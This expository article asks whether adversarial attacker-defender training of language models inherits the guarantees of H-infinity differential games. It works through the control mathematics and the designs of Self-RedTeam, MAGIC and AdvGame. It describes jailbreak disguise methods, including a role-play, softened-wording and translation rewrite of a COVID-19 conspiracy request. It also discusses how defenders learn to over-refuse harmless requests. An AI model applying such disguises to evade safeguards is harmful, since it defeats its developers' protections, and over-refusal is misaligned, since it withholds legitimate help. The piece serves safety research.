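# Does two-player adversarial training of language models inherit the logic of differential games?

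## Background: adversaries in control theory and in language-model training

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep working when conditions differ from the designer's model. The designer of an autopilot, for example, knows roughly how the aircraft responds to the elevator but not what the wind will do, so they imagine an opponent who picks the most damaging gusts. A design that works against this opponent also works in ordinary weather, because the opponent could have chosen ordinary weather. H-infinity control, the best-known version of the method, limits the worst-case ratio of output energy (how far and how long the aircraft strays from its course) to disturbance energy (how hard and how long the wind pushes).

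Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do something that looks similar. They train a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, for example, and users then find wordings that get around the training. Several research groups therefore train a second language model to write such wordings, and train the chatbot against it in repeated rounds. Some of these groups describe this as a game and prove that the chatbot's replies are safe at the game's equilibrium.

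An H-infinity designer builds a controller to withstand the worst gust of wind and gets a proof that covers gusts nobody has simulated. A developer who trains a chatbot against a writer of hostile prompts gets a comparable proof only if the training shares the mathematical structure on which the H-infinity proof rests. Otherwise the training may still help, but the evidence for it comes only from the attacks that people happened to try.

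The defender is the language model that developers want to make safe, and the attacker is the model that writes prompts against it. In robust control, the defender corresponds to the controller, and the attacker corresponds to the disturbance player, an imagined opponent.

### Games and saddle points

In mathematics, a game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff for every combination of moves. It is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a bet between two people. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. An autopilot's strategy is a function from the aircraft's current state to an elevator angle, and a chatbot's strategy assigns a probability distribution over replies to every possible prompt.

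Suppose the designer of a small drone can choose a cautious or an aggressive setting, and the disturbance player can choose steady wind or gusts. The entries below show the drift in metres, which the designer wants to minimize and the disturbance player wants to maximize.

| | Steady wind | Gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious setting | 2 | 3 |
| Aggressive setting | 1 | 5 |

A best response is the move that does best against a given move of the other side. Against steady wind the designer's best response is the aggressive setting (1 metre instead of 2), and against gusts it is the cautious one (3 instead of 5). For the disturbance player, gusts are the best response to either setting. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and this table has one: cautious setting, gusts. In a zero-sum game the usual name for such a pair is a saddle point,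 and the payoff there, 3 metres, is the value of the game. Write J(u, w) for the drift under setting u and wind w, and mark the saddle-point choices with stars. Then

J(u\*, w) ≤ J(u\*, w\*) ≤ J(u, w\*) for every u and w.

In the inequality 2 ≤ 3 ≤ 5, the 2 comes from deviating to steady wind and the 5 from deviating to the aggressive setting.

A safety engineer cares about the left half, which guarantees that the cautious drone drifts at most 3 metres whichever wind blows, even when the wind is not an opponent. The right half means that no other setting has a better worst case. Mazumdar (2020), in *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory*, separates the two ideas by defining the guaranteed performance of a decision as any number that the cost stays below for all disturbances, and the optimal decision as the one with the smallest such number. The aggressive setting also has a guarantee,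 but a worse one, of about 5 metres. So a controller can have a valid bound without being at an equilibrium, provided someone can work out its worst case. The drawback of robustness is that in steady wind the cautious drone drifts twice as far as the aggressive one.

Some tables have no saddle point. For example, suppose a filter can screen prompts for role-play or for translation but not for both, and an attacker must pick one of these two disguises. The attack succeeds unless the filter screens for the chosen disguise, so whoever moves last wins. If each side instead chooses by flipping a fair coin, the attack succeeds half the time and neither side can do better by deviating, which gives the game a saddle point. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a saddle point once the players may randomise.

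Control theorists usually write the objective as a cost, which the controller minimises, while machine-learning researchers write it as a reward, which the defender maximises. This difference in convention swaps the min and the max but changes nothing else.

### Jailbreaks, judges and adversarial training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes one that its attacker devised from a request for a blog post endorsing the theory that drug companies developed the COVID-19 virus for profit. The attacker recast the request as a role-play in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, softened "endorse" to "explore", and added a translation into French to disguise it further.

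Harm in text has no unit of measurement, as drift does, so the payoff has to come from a judge model that scores prompts and responses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier named WildGuard for most of its training runs. WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. When a harmful prompt draws a harmful response, the attacker gains what the defender loses. The refusal label is there to prevent over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Without it, a defender could win every round by refusing every request. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that draw a harmful response.

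Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an adversary picks to make it fail. In *CHASE* (2026), one defender trained on prompts that an attacker had discovered by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), with no jailbreak templates to copy. It then resisted five kinds of attack that were absent from its training. An otherwise identical defender, trained on one fixed family of attacks, did not generalise in this way. This is a good argument for a live opponent, but the result covers only five kinds of attack, whereas the left half of the saddle-point inequality covers every move the opponent has.

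### From pursuit games to robots

Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of differential games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s and set it out in a book in 1965. In a differential game, a state x, such as the positions and speeds of a pursuer and an evader, changes in continuous time according to dx/dt = f(x, u, w), where u and w are the two players' moves at that instant. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation determines the value of the game at every state, and both players' best moves follow from it.

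Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard gave H-infinity control this form in their book *H-infinity Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, first published in 1991. The controller chooses u, the disturbance player chooses w, and the payoff is

∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt,

where z is the error that the controller should keep small. The disturbance player gains from error but pays γ² for every unit of energy it spends. Control theorists call this a soft-constrained game: the adversary may do anything, at a price. If a controller starting from rest can hold the payoff at or below zero against every w, output energy never exceeds γ² times disturbance energy. The number γ is the attenuation level.

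Morimoto and Doya's conference paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which preceded their 2005 journal article of the same name, brought this game into machine learning. It kept the payoff that penalizes disturbance and a variant of Isaacs's equation, but learned the solution instead of deriving it by hand. An "actor" controls the system, a "disturber" pushes against it, and a third component estimates the value of each state. The method could be checked on a pendulum near its upright position, where the linear theory gives an exact answer. The learned value function converged to that answer, and the learned strategies came close. On the full swing-up task, where no exact answer was available, a controller trained on a 1-kilogram pendulum also swung up a 3-kilogram one with thirty times the friction. A standard reinforcement-learning controller could not, though it needed fewer swings under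 the original conditions.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to simulated robots that walk, hop and swim, with neural networks for both players. They cite Başar and Bernhard's formulation as their model and Morimoto and Doya as its source in reinforcement learning, but they cap the force the adversary can apply instead of penalizing each unit of energy it uses. Because the computation needed to solve for the equilibrium directly grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces, they alternate between training the controller against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen controller. The resulting controllers coped better than standard ones with changed masses and friction. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy beat the best standard one on two of five tasks (5,854 points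 against 5,418 for the walker, for instance), tied on one and fell slightly short on the other two.

A method can come from the control tradition and still lack its formal guarantees. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) traces robust reinforcement learning back to H-infinity differential games, which it describes as giving strong guarantees but being intractable beyond low-dimensional systems. Its own objective, the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance, closely resembles the H-infinity criterion. However, the paper calls the analogy motivational and disclaims any formal guarantee, because it evaluates the ratio against one trained adversary, whereas the H-infinity criterion takes the worst case over all disturbances.

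### From adversarial examples to attacker models

The machine-learning line begins with pictures. In the early 2010s researchers found that tiny changes to an image's pixels, invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy trained classifiers on such adversarial examples in a 2015 paper. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), wrote the practice as a min-max problem:

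min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, L the error, and δ a change to the image from an allowed set S, typically one in which no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. The formula includes an adversary and a limit on what it can do, but the game does not unfold over time. The adversary perturbs the image once, the classifier answers once, and the process starts over with the next image.

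Adversaries appeared later in language-model training. Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* in 2022. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) credits the 2022 paper with introducing the practice of training one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. In such work, the target stays fixed while the attacker learns.

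The next step was to train both attacker and defender. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles in turn. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, introduce AdvGame, which trains two separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is an unsafe defender. Wen and colleagues also keep the models separate, and they treat each exchange as a sequential game in which the attacker moves first. *DACE* (2026) uses the same sequential game and adds remedies for attackers that settle into a few successful tricks during training and defenders that forget how to handle old ones.

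### What the language-model papers cite

Reference lists are a direct but crude way to check whether control theory influenced this work. The table covers three attacker-defender papers. "Control line" refers to Isaacs, Başar and Bernhard, Morimoto and Doya, and Pinto and colleagues.

| Paper | Nash (1950) | Madry (2018) | Ethan Perez (2022) | Control line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Self-RedTeam) | yes | no | yes | none |
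| Paulus and colleagues (AdvGame) | yes | yes | no | none |
| Wen and colleagues (MAGIC) | no | no | no | none |

Liu and colleagues base their safety theorem on Nash and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Paulus and colleagues take the idea of adversarial training from Madry and the existence of a minimax equilibrium from Nash. They also cite George Brown's 1951 paper on fictitious play, a method in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. Wen and colleagues build mainly on the other two systems. Self-RedTeam does borrow from control theory in one respect. Its training penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, and for this the researchers cite earlier work on "KL-control", a technique from stochastic optimal control, which is a branch of control theory without an opponent.

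Pinto and colleagues cite the 2015 adversarial-examples paper, so researchers on the control side knew of the machine-learning work by 2017. But nothing in these three reference lists shows that the machine-learning researchers knew of the control work.

This evidence comes from only three papers, and *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) cites a further 2026 work that treats jailbreak defence as a dynamic Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Control theorists also study games of this type. A paper can also draw on work it does not cite. Morimoto and Doya list six references, none of them to Isaacs, although their central equation bears his name. The most plausible reading is that both lines descend from the zero-sum game theory of von Neumann and Nash, and so can share features that neither copied from the other. Only a comparison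 of the mathematics can establish which features those are.

### Five parts to look for

The H-infinity game yields its bound because the following five features work together. A training scheme inherits the game's logic only if it keeps all five, regardless of which papers it cites. A scheme that keeps only some of them may well make a model harder to break, but the theorem does not apply to it.

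1. Opposed payoffs. In the H-infinity game one number serves both players, so a ceiling on what the adversary can gain is a ceiling on the harm. Paulus and colleagues deny that language-model safety has this form. An attacker that earns the exact negative of the defender's reward can win by provoking gibberish, so they reward it for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused.

2. An order of moves with a saddle point. In a differential game both players act at every instant, and Isaacs's condition requires the min-max and the max-min to agree there, so that moving second brings no advantage. *Zero-sum Positional Differential Games As A Framework For Robust Reinforcement Learning* contains a proof that under this condition a single Q-function, an estimate of the long-run payoff of each move in each state, approximately solves the game for both orders. A chatbot always replies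 after reading the prompt. Wen and colleagues accordingly use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which demands a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

3. A state that evolves under both players. Where the aircraft is after a gust depends on the gust and on the elevator, and the next gust meets it there. One prompt and one reply leave no such trace. A long conversation might, and so might a run in which a model edits files or sends messages.

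4. A price or budget on the adversary. Lee and Lee describe what happens without one: the adversary raises the cost as far as it likes by pushing harder, and learning breaks down. Text has no obvious counterpart to energy. The nearest candidate is a penalty that Paulus and colleagues subtract from the attacker's reward, in proportion to the KL divergence between the attacker and its starting model. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty occupies the same place in the formula as γ²|w|², which does not yet make it a bound on harm.

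5. A method that finds the solution. For linear systems the H-infinity designer solves a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, and reads off the best controller and the worst disturbance together. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Wen and colleagues describe an exact equilibrium as generally intractable and approximate it by training each side in turn, while their theorem applies to the equilibrium itself.

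## What the disturbance game proves in H-infinity control

The H-infinity bound takes about a page of algebra to prove, and the algebra needs all five features. It concerns a system that changes in steps. If x is the current state, u the controller's move and w the disturbance, then the next state, x′, is

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw.

For an aircraft, x is a list of numbers such as height, speed and pitch, and A, B and C are matrices. The argument is the same when x is a single number, and the arithmetic is easier to check. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use such a system, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and C = −0.15, to show that training a controller and an adversary in alternation can make the system unstable. Without control or disturbance, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes nearly 20 after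 three steps. One unit of disturbance moves the state a third as far as one unit of control.

Each step adds Qx² + Ru² to the output energy in the H-infinity ratio, with Q = R = 1 in this example. This penalizes both deviation and the effort of correcting it. The disturbance energy is the sum of w² over time.

### From a ratio to a price

Searching directly for the controller with the smallest worst-case ratio is hard. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, explains that the tractable problem runs the other way: fix γ, then ask whether any controller can meet it. Multiplying out the ratio turns this into a question about a difference. From rest, a controller meets γ exactly when

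max over w of (total cost − γ² × disturbance energy) ≤ 0.

The expression in brackets is the payoff of the soft-constrained game. The designer solves the game for one γ, then lowers γ and solves it again. The search ends at a threshold γ\*. In *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, Wu, Zhu and Su (2026) define γ\* as the infimum of the values of γ for which a stabilising saddle point exists.

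Capping the disturbance can destroy the saddle point, even though a cap looks like a more natural limit than a penalty. In one step of the scalar system from x = 0, with cost x′² + u² and |w| ≤ 1, a controller that moves first does best with u = 0, and a disturbance of size 1 then gives a cost of 0.0225. If the disturbance player moves first, the controller can cancel part of the disturbance and reduce the cost to 0.0187. The cost depends on who moves first, so no saddle point exists. If the cap is replaced by a penalty on the disturbance player of more than 0.0225 per unit of w², the best disturbance is zero in either order, and the payoff is zero.

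Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings find the same second-mover advantage in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* when they cap the total energy of the disturbance over many steps. According to *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026), researchers in the Soviet Union and the West formulated disturbance rejection as a game in the 1960s, mostly without a penalty on the disturbance, and progress soon stalled because the two orders of play gave different answers even for linear systems. George Zames introduced the attenuation level in the 1980s. Mannini and Rawlings liken it to a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty that an optimiser puts on a constraint in order to remove it.

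### The guarantee, step by step

Suppose the value of the game from state x is Px², for some number P ≥ 0 that is still unknown. The value today has to equal today's payoff plus the value tomorrow when both players choose well, so

Px² = min over u, max over w of [Qx² + Ru² − γ²w² + Px′²].

This is Isaacs's equation for a game in steps. The disturbance appears twice in the bracket: directly, at the price γ², and through the next state, where a push w adds C²Pw². If γ² is greater than C²P, the bracket is a hill as a function of w, with a single top. If γ² is smaller, a bigger push always earns more and there is no maximum. The condition that keeps the disturbance player's problem bounded is therefore

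γ² > C²P.

As a function of u the bracket is always a valley, because R + B²P is positive. A valley in one direction and a hill in the other give a saddle point, and setting both slopes to zero locates it:

Ru = −BPx′ and γ²w = CPx′.

Substituting these moves into the dynamics gives x′ = Ax/Λ, where Λ = 1 + (B²/R − C²/γ²)P. Substituting them into the bracket leaves an equation for P alone:

P = Q + A²P/Λ.

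This is the game Riccati equation. The control term B²/R makes Λ larger and P smaller, and the disturbance term C²/γ² does the opposite. With several state variables, P becomes a matrix, the equation becomes P = Q + AᵀPΛ⁻¹A with Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²CCᵀ)P, and the condition requires γ²I − CᵀPC to be positive definite. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) states this version for C equal to the identity. Wu and colleagues give the continuous-time counterpart, 0 = AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + γ⁻²PCCᵀP, in which the two players' terms again have opposite signs.

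Zhang and colleagues set γ² = 2.0736, so γ = 1.44. One way to solve the equation is to start from P = 1, the weight on the final state, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. This gives 7.1, 22.9, 32.0, 33.7 and 33.9, converging to P ≈ 33.97. The condition holds because C²P is 0.76, well below γ². The saddle-point moves are u = 5.4957x for the controller and w = −0.8834x for the disturbance player. (Zhang and colleagues write u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so they report K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834.) When both players make these moves, each state is about 0.36 times the one before. Even against the worst disturbance, the controller stabilises a system that would otherwise grow 2.7-fold per step.

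The bound now follows in two lines. Keep the controller at u = 5.4957x and let w be any number at all. The bracket is a hill with its top at Px², so

Qx² + Ru² − γ²w² + Px′² = Px² − 1.31(w + 0.8834x)² ≤ Px².

Write this inequality for every step and add them up. The Px′² on the left at one step cancels the Px² on the right at the next, and the last Px′² can go because it is never negative. What remains is

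total cost ≤ γ² × disturbance energy + Px₀²,

where x₀ is the starting state. For the scalar system the right-hand side is 2.07 times the disturbance energy plus 33.97x₀².

This is the left half of the saddle-point inequality. The right half, that no other controller does better against the worst disturbance, needs a restriction. Suppose the disturbance player commits to w = −0.8834x and the controller does nothing. The state explodes, but each step adds x² to the payoff for the state and subtracts 1.62x² for the disturbance. The payoff therefore falls to minus infinity, which counts as a win for the controller even though the system has blown up. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by comparing only pairs of strategies that keep the system stable. Bernhard reports Evangelos Mageirou's general result that on an infinite horizon the game can have the value Px² even though the disturbance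 player's formula is not an equilibrium strategy. The guarantee still holds because its proof doesn't use the right half.

### What the bound covers

If the system starts at rest, the total penalty on deviation and effort is at most 2.07 times the energy of whatever pushes it. If it starts away from rest, the bound increases by an amount that depends only on the starting point. For ten pushes of size 1 from rest, the bound is 20.7 and the actual penalty is 11.2.

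The derivation does not restrict how w arises, so w may be random, periodic, a nonlinear function of the state, or chosen by an opponent who knows the controller. The worst disturbance is a simple multiple of x, but the controller also tolerates nonlinear ones, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The proof does not need to list or sample disturbances, because the single-step inequality holds for every real number w.

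The bound also covers some errors in the model, for the same reason. Suppose the true growth factor is 2.7 + ε instead of 2.7. The extra term εx acts on the state exactly as a disturbance w = −εx/0.15 would. If the energy of this disturbance is always less than 1/2.07 of the cost, the bound keeps the cost finite. The condition holds when ε is between about −0.58 and 0.58, so the controller stabilises the system for any true factor between 2.12 and 3.28, even one that varies from step to step. This is a case of the small-gain theorem. As Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) summarise it in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, if the attenuation level is below γ, the system stays stable when any stable unmodelled component with a gain below 1/γ feeds the output back into the disturbance. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal)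 Designs*, describe the aim of the subject as acceptable performance for a whole family of systems.

The controller's true attenuation level is lower than the bound of 1.44. Under a steady disturbance of 1, the state settles 0.194 away from zero and the cost is 1.17 per step, below the limit of 1.44² ≈ 2.07. For this controller, no disturbance gives a higher ratio of cost to disturbance energy than a long steady one, so the true level is √1.17, or about 1.08. For any stabilising gain K in the scalar system, the true level is |C|√(Q + RK²) / (1 − |A − BK|). The table uses this formula to compare four controllers. Its last column gives the total cost when the system starts at x = 1 and no disturbance follows.

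| Controller | How the designer arrives at it | True attenuation level | Cost with no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 4.60x | Any gain that stabilises the undisturbed system | 1.91 | 36.7 |
| u = 5.20x | Cheapest when there is no disturbance | 1.24 | 32.2 |
| u = 5.50x | Saddle point at γ = 1.44 | 1.08 | 32.9 |
| u = 6.00x | Smallest worst-case ratio | 0.91 | 37.0 |

At γ = 1.44 the game changes little in this example. The controller that ignores disturbances would also have met the target, and the game's controller has a 2% higher cost in calm conditions. At the smallest attainable γ, the increase is 15%. To study this conservatism in general, Karapetyan and colleagues compare the H-infinity controller with one that knows the whole disturbance in advance. They prove that the H-infinity controller's extra cost is at most k₁d + k₂d², where k₁ and k₂ are constants and d is the size of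 the gap between the actual disturbance and the worst case.

### Checking a controller without solving the game

The bounded real lemma can test a controller even if it did not come from a game, such as one that an engineer tuned by hand or a learning algorithm found. In the version that Zhang and colleagues prove in their 2019 paper, three statements about a stabilising gain K are equivalent: the attenuation level is below γ; the Riccati equation, with K held fixed, has a stabilising solution that satisfies the boundedness condition; and some P > 0 satisfies a strict matrix inequality.

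The matrix inequality is the easiest to use. Write a = A − BK for the factor by which the controlled state shrinks when nothing disturbs it. In the scalar case the test asks for a P that makes this matrix negative definite:

| | x | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | Q + RK² + a²P − P | aPC |
| w | aPC | C²P − γ² |

The matrix is negative definite if the expression it represents is below zero for every x and w other than x = w = 0. That expression is the one-step inequality from the proof with everything moved to one side, so a single suitable P proves the bound for all disturbances. For the saddle-point controller, P = 40 works. The matrix then has diagonal entries −6.74 and −1.17 and off-diagonal entry −1.36. It is negative definite because both diagonal entries are negative and their product, 7.91, exceeds the square of the off-diagonal entry, 1.85. The bound with P = 40 has a larger starting term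 than the one with P = 33.97, but the same γ.

For the controller u = 4.60x, no P passes the lemma's test. The controller stabilises the system when nothing disturbs it, with a = 0.63, but its true level of 1.91 is above 1.44. With a disturbance penalty of 2.07, the disturbance player can therefore increase its gain without limit, so the problem of choosing the worst disturbance against this controller has no solution, as Zhang and colleagues found. The lemma separates robust controllers from those that are only stable without disturbances. With more state variables, finding P becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that reliable software can solve.

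### When the price is too low

Lowering γ strengthens the guarantee until no controller can meet it. For the scalar system, substituting the boundary case γ² = C²P into the Riccati equation reduces Λ to B²P/R, which gives P = Q + A²R/B² = 37 and a limit of γ\* = 0.15 × √37 ≈ 0.912. The controller at this limit is u = 6x, which completely cancels the current state's effect on the next one because 2.7 − 0.45 × 6 = 0. Each push then affects exactly one later state and adds 37 × 0.0225 = 0.8325 per unit of w² to the disturbance player's payoff, before the penalty of γ² per unit of w². Every push therefore lowers that player's net payoff when γ² is just above 0.8325 and raises it when γ² is below.

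If γ = 0.8, the penalty on the disturbance is γ² = 0.64 per unit of w². Repeating the backward calculation from P = 1 gives 7.2, 24.9 and 36.1. With three moves left, the disturbance player's first push adds at most 0.0225 × 24.9 = 0.56 per unit of w² to later costs. This is less than the penalty, so the game still has a solution. With four moves left, the first push adds 0.81, which exceeds the penalty. A push of 10 from rest then yields a net gain of 17, a push of 100 yields 1,728, and the gain grows without limit as the push gets larger. The controller cannot prevent this by any choice of u, linear or not, because the gain comes from the w² term, which u does not affect. The payoff is therefore infinite, and no bound of the form "cost at most 0.64 times energy" exists.

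The Riccati equation alone does not reveal this. At γ = 0.8 it still has a positive solution, P ≈ 38.7, from which a designer could compute a sensible-looking controller, u = 6.29x. That controller stabilises the system, but its true attenuation level is 1.10, which misses the 0.8 the designer asked for and is worse than the 0.91 of u = 6x. Only the condition γ² > C²P reveals the failure. In continuous time the corresponding failure usually shows up in the equation, because the solution P(t) blows up at an instant that Bernhard calls a conjugate point. He adds that in special cases a saddle point survives a conjugate point.

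### What the proof needs

A similar bound for any other game would have to supply the same ingredients, and some of them allow more slack than others.

The proof needs the dynamics because A, B and C appear in the equation for P, but the designer need not know their values beforehand. Wu and colleagues recover the saddle-point strategies from a single batch of recorded data without estimating the matrices. The data must satisfy a rank condition, which means roughly that the recorded motions vary enough to distinguish one pair of strategies from another. The small-gain argument also tolerates moderate errors in the dynamics. But the system must be linear up to a disturbance of limited gain. Without a law connecting x, u and w to x′, the one-step inequality would not constrain the next state, and the sum over steps would not telescope.

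The payoff has to curve upward in the control and, once the penalty on the disturbance is large enough, downward in the disturbance. This curvature is why setting both slopes to zero was enough to find the saddle point, and why the order of moves did not matter at each step. It holds for the moves but does not carry over to the parameters of the strategies. Zhang and colleagues note that the cost as a function of the gains K and L is neither convex in K nor concave in L, although in this linear setting every point where both slopes vanish is still a Nash equilibrium under standard conditions.

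The disturbance needs a measurable size that adds up over time. The sum of w² works because each step contributes its own term, so the designer can penalise the disturbance step by step. A limit on the total would force the players to track how much of the allowance remains. Mannini and Rawlings show that this adds the remaining allowance to the state, which makes the problem intractable to solve directly, and that a multiplier on the allowance removes this extra state. The multiplier is then no longer constant. For starting states in an ellipsoid around zero, the optimal controller is the ordinary linear H-infinity one. Outside the ellipsoid, the controller must solve a small optimisation problem for the multiplier at every step, so even a linear system needs nonlinear control. Mannini and colleagues find that for very large starting states the controller approaches the one that ignores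 disturbances, as one would expect, since a limited wind matters little to an aircraft already far off course.

Finally, the proof depends on what each player knows when it moves. The controller in the scalar system measures x before each move but not the current w. If it could measure w as well, it could play u = 6x − w/3, which holds the state at exactly zero from rest with a control penalty of only w²/9 per push, an attenuation level of 0.33 instead of 0.91. A chatbot that reads the prompt before replying has the same advantage. A controller that measured nothing and fixed its moves in advance would do far worse, because a single push of 1, left uncorrected, grows to a deviation of more than 1,100 within ten steps. In Bernhard's continuous-time conditions, a saddle point in which both players commit to schedules beforehand also requires a second Riccati equation, without the control term,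 to have a solution.

A guarantee is still possible when measurements are noisy or incomplete, but the conditions for it change. Bernhard's version for imperfect measurements needs one Riccati equation for control, another for estimation and a condition linking the two. The controller then acts on a worst-case estimate of the state instead of the true state. Xiang and Shi (2026), in *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint*, go further by giving the disturbance player complete information and the controller only part of it, in a random system that switches between regimes such as rising and falling stock markets. They still derive a threshold for γ and a saddle point that meets the H-infinity criterion.

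## How attacker and defender language models are trained together

Researchers have an attacker and a defender play many short rounds and adjust both slightly after each batch, because language-model games have no Riccati equation to solve. Most systems structure a round the same way. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues developed at the University of Washington, is the simplest example because its judge gives yes-or-no labels.

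### One round of training

A round begins with a seed, a short request that the attacker will rewrite. Liu and colleagues take 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts. A harmful seed might be a request for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one a request for a program that reads public government files.

The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. The attacker has to hide the purpose of a harmful seed without changing it, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. Both models reason in private before they write, and the defender sees only the prompt.

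WildGuard, the judge, then labels the prompt and the reply, and these labels determine two rewards. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second fixed amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the negatives of the defender's. If both amounts are 1, these are the possible outcomes.

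| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The last stage is the update, in which reinforcement learning makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose four defender replies earn 2, 2, 0 and −2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.66, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The training step raises the probability of the first two replies in proportion to their scores and lowers that of the other two, including the one that earned 0.

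The attacker's prompts go through the same calculation with their own mean and standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical, because a single model has to learn from rewards of opposite sign. They subtract the penalty for drifting from the starting model before computing the scores. A full run takes about 200 updates and two to four hours on four GPUs.

Researchers want an attacker that keeps changing because the defender's replies are scored relative to one another. Several other systems use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of replies to the same prompt. If all the replies earn the same reward, every score is zero and the defender learns nothing from that prompt, so an attack it always handles is useless for training. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from a team at Microsoft, describes the same problem at the start of training. When both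 models begin untrained, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The team therefore first trains the attacker alone against a frozen target.

### Harmless seeds and faithful rewrites

The refusal label can prevent over-refusal only if some of the seeds are harmless. Wen and colleagues trained one defender by reinforcement learning on plain harmful requests only, with no attacker, and compared it with a defender from their full system, MAGIC. Both started from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. On WildJailbreak, the first defender answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks, while MAGIC's answered 96.8% and the original Qwen model 99.2%. The first defender was better at resisting disguised harmful prompts, which succeeded 12.7% of the time against it and 19.8% against MAGIC's.

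Harmless seeds discourage the defender from refusing everything only if the attacker keeps them harmless. In Self-RedTeam's game, the attacker has an incentive to change them, because the table gives it a reward of at most 0 for a harmless prompt but 2 for a harmful one that gets an answer. If it turned every harmless seed into a harmful request, the defender could safely go back to refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore add to the attacker's reward when WildGuard puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as its seed, and subtract the same amount when it does not.

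If this faithfulness reward is also 1, an attacker that turns a harmless seed into a successful harmful request gets 2 − 1 = 1. It gets the same total, 0 + 1 = 1, for a faithful rewrite that provokes an unnecessary refusal. The faithful rewrite scores higher only if the faithfulness reward is greater than 1.

MAGIC has no faithfulness reward, and it scores refusals by the class of the seed, even if the rewritten prompt belongs to a different class. Suppose the attacker waters down a harmful seed until the prompt is harmless. The defender earns 2 for refusing but 0 for answering, because it gains 1 for a harmless reply and loses 1 for failing to refuse. It therefore learns to refuse a harmless request, and the attacker does better than if it had sent a harmful prompt that the defender refused. MAGIC's COVID-19 rewrite moved in this direction by softening "endorse" to "explore". This incentive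 may explain some of the over-refusal that Wen and colleagues measured in their larger model.

### One model or two

Training Self-RedTeam's single model only on the game made it worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4o's, the 14-billion-parameter version's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in ordinary training on 30,000 examples that the starting model wrote. This raised the win rate to 38.1% but weakened the defence, increasing the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% without the extra examples to 37.2% with them.

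MAGIC trains separate attacker and defender models in turn. An off-the-shelf model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on 8,800 worked examples covering 20 ways of disguising a request. In the rounds that follow, the attacker is first frozen and writes one prompt per seed, while the defender writes a group of replies and learns from their relative scores. Then the defender is frozen, and the attacker writes a group of prompts per seed and learns from the defender's replies. A classifier, Qwen3Guard, judges the replies, and those it marks "controversial" count as harmful.

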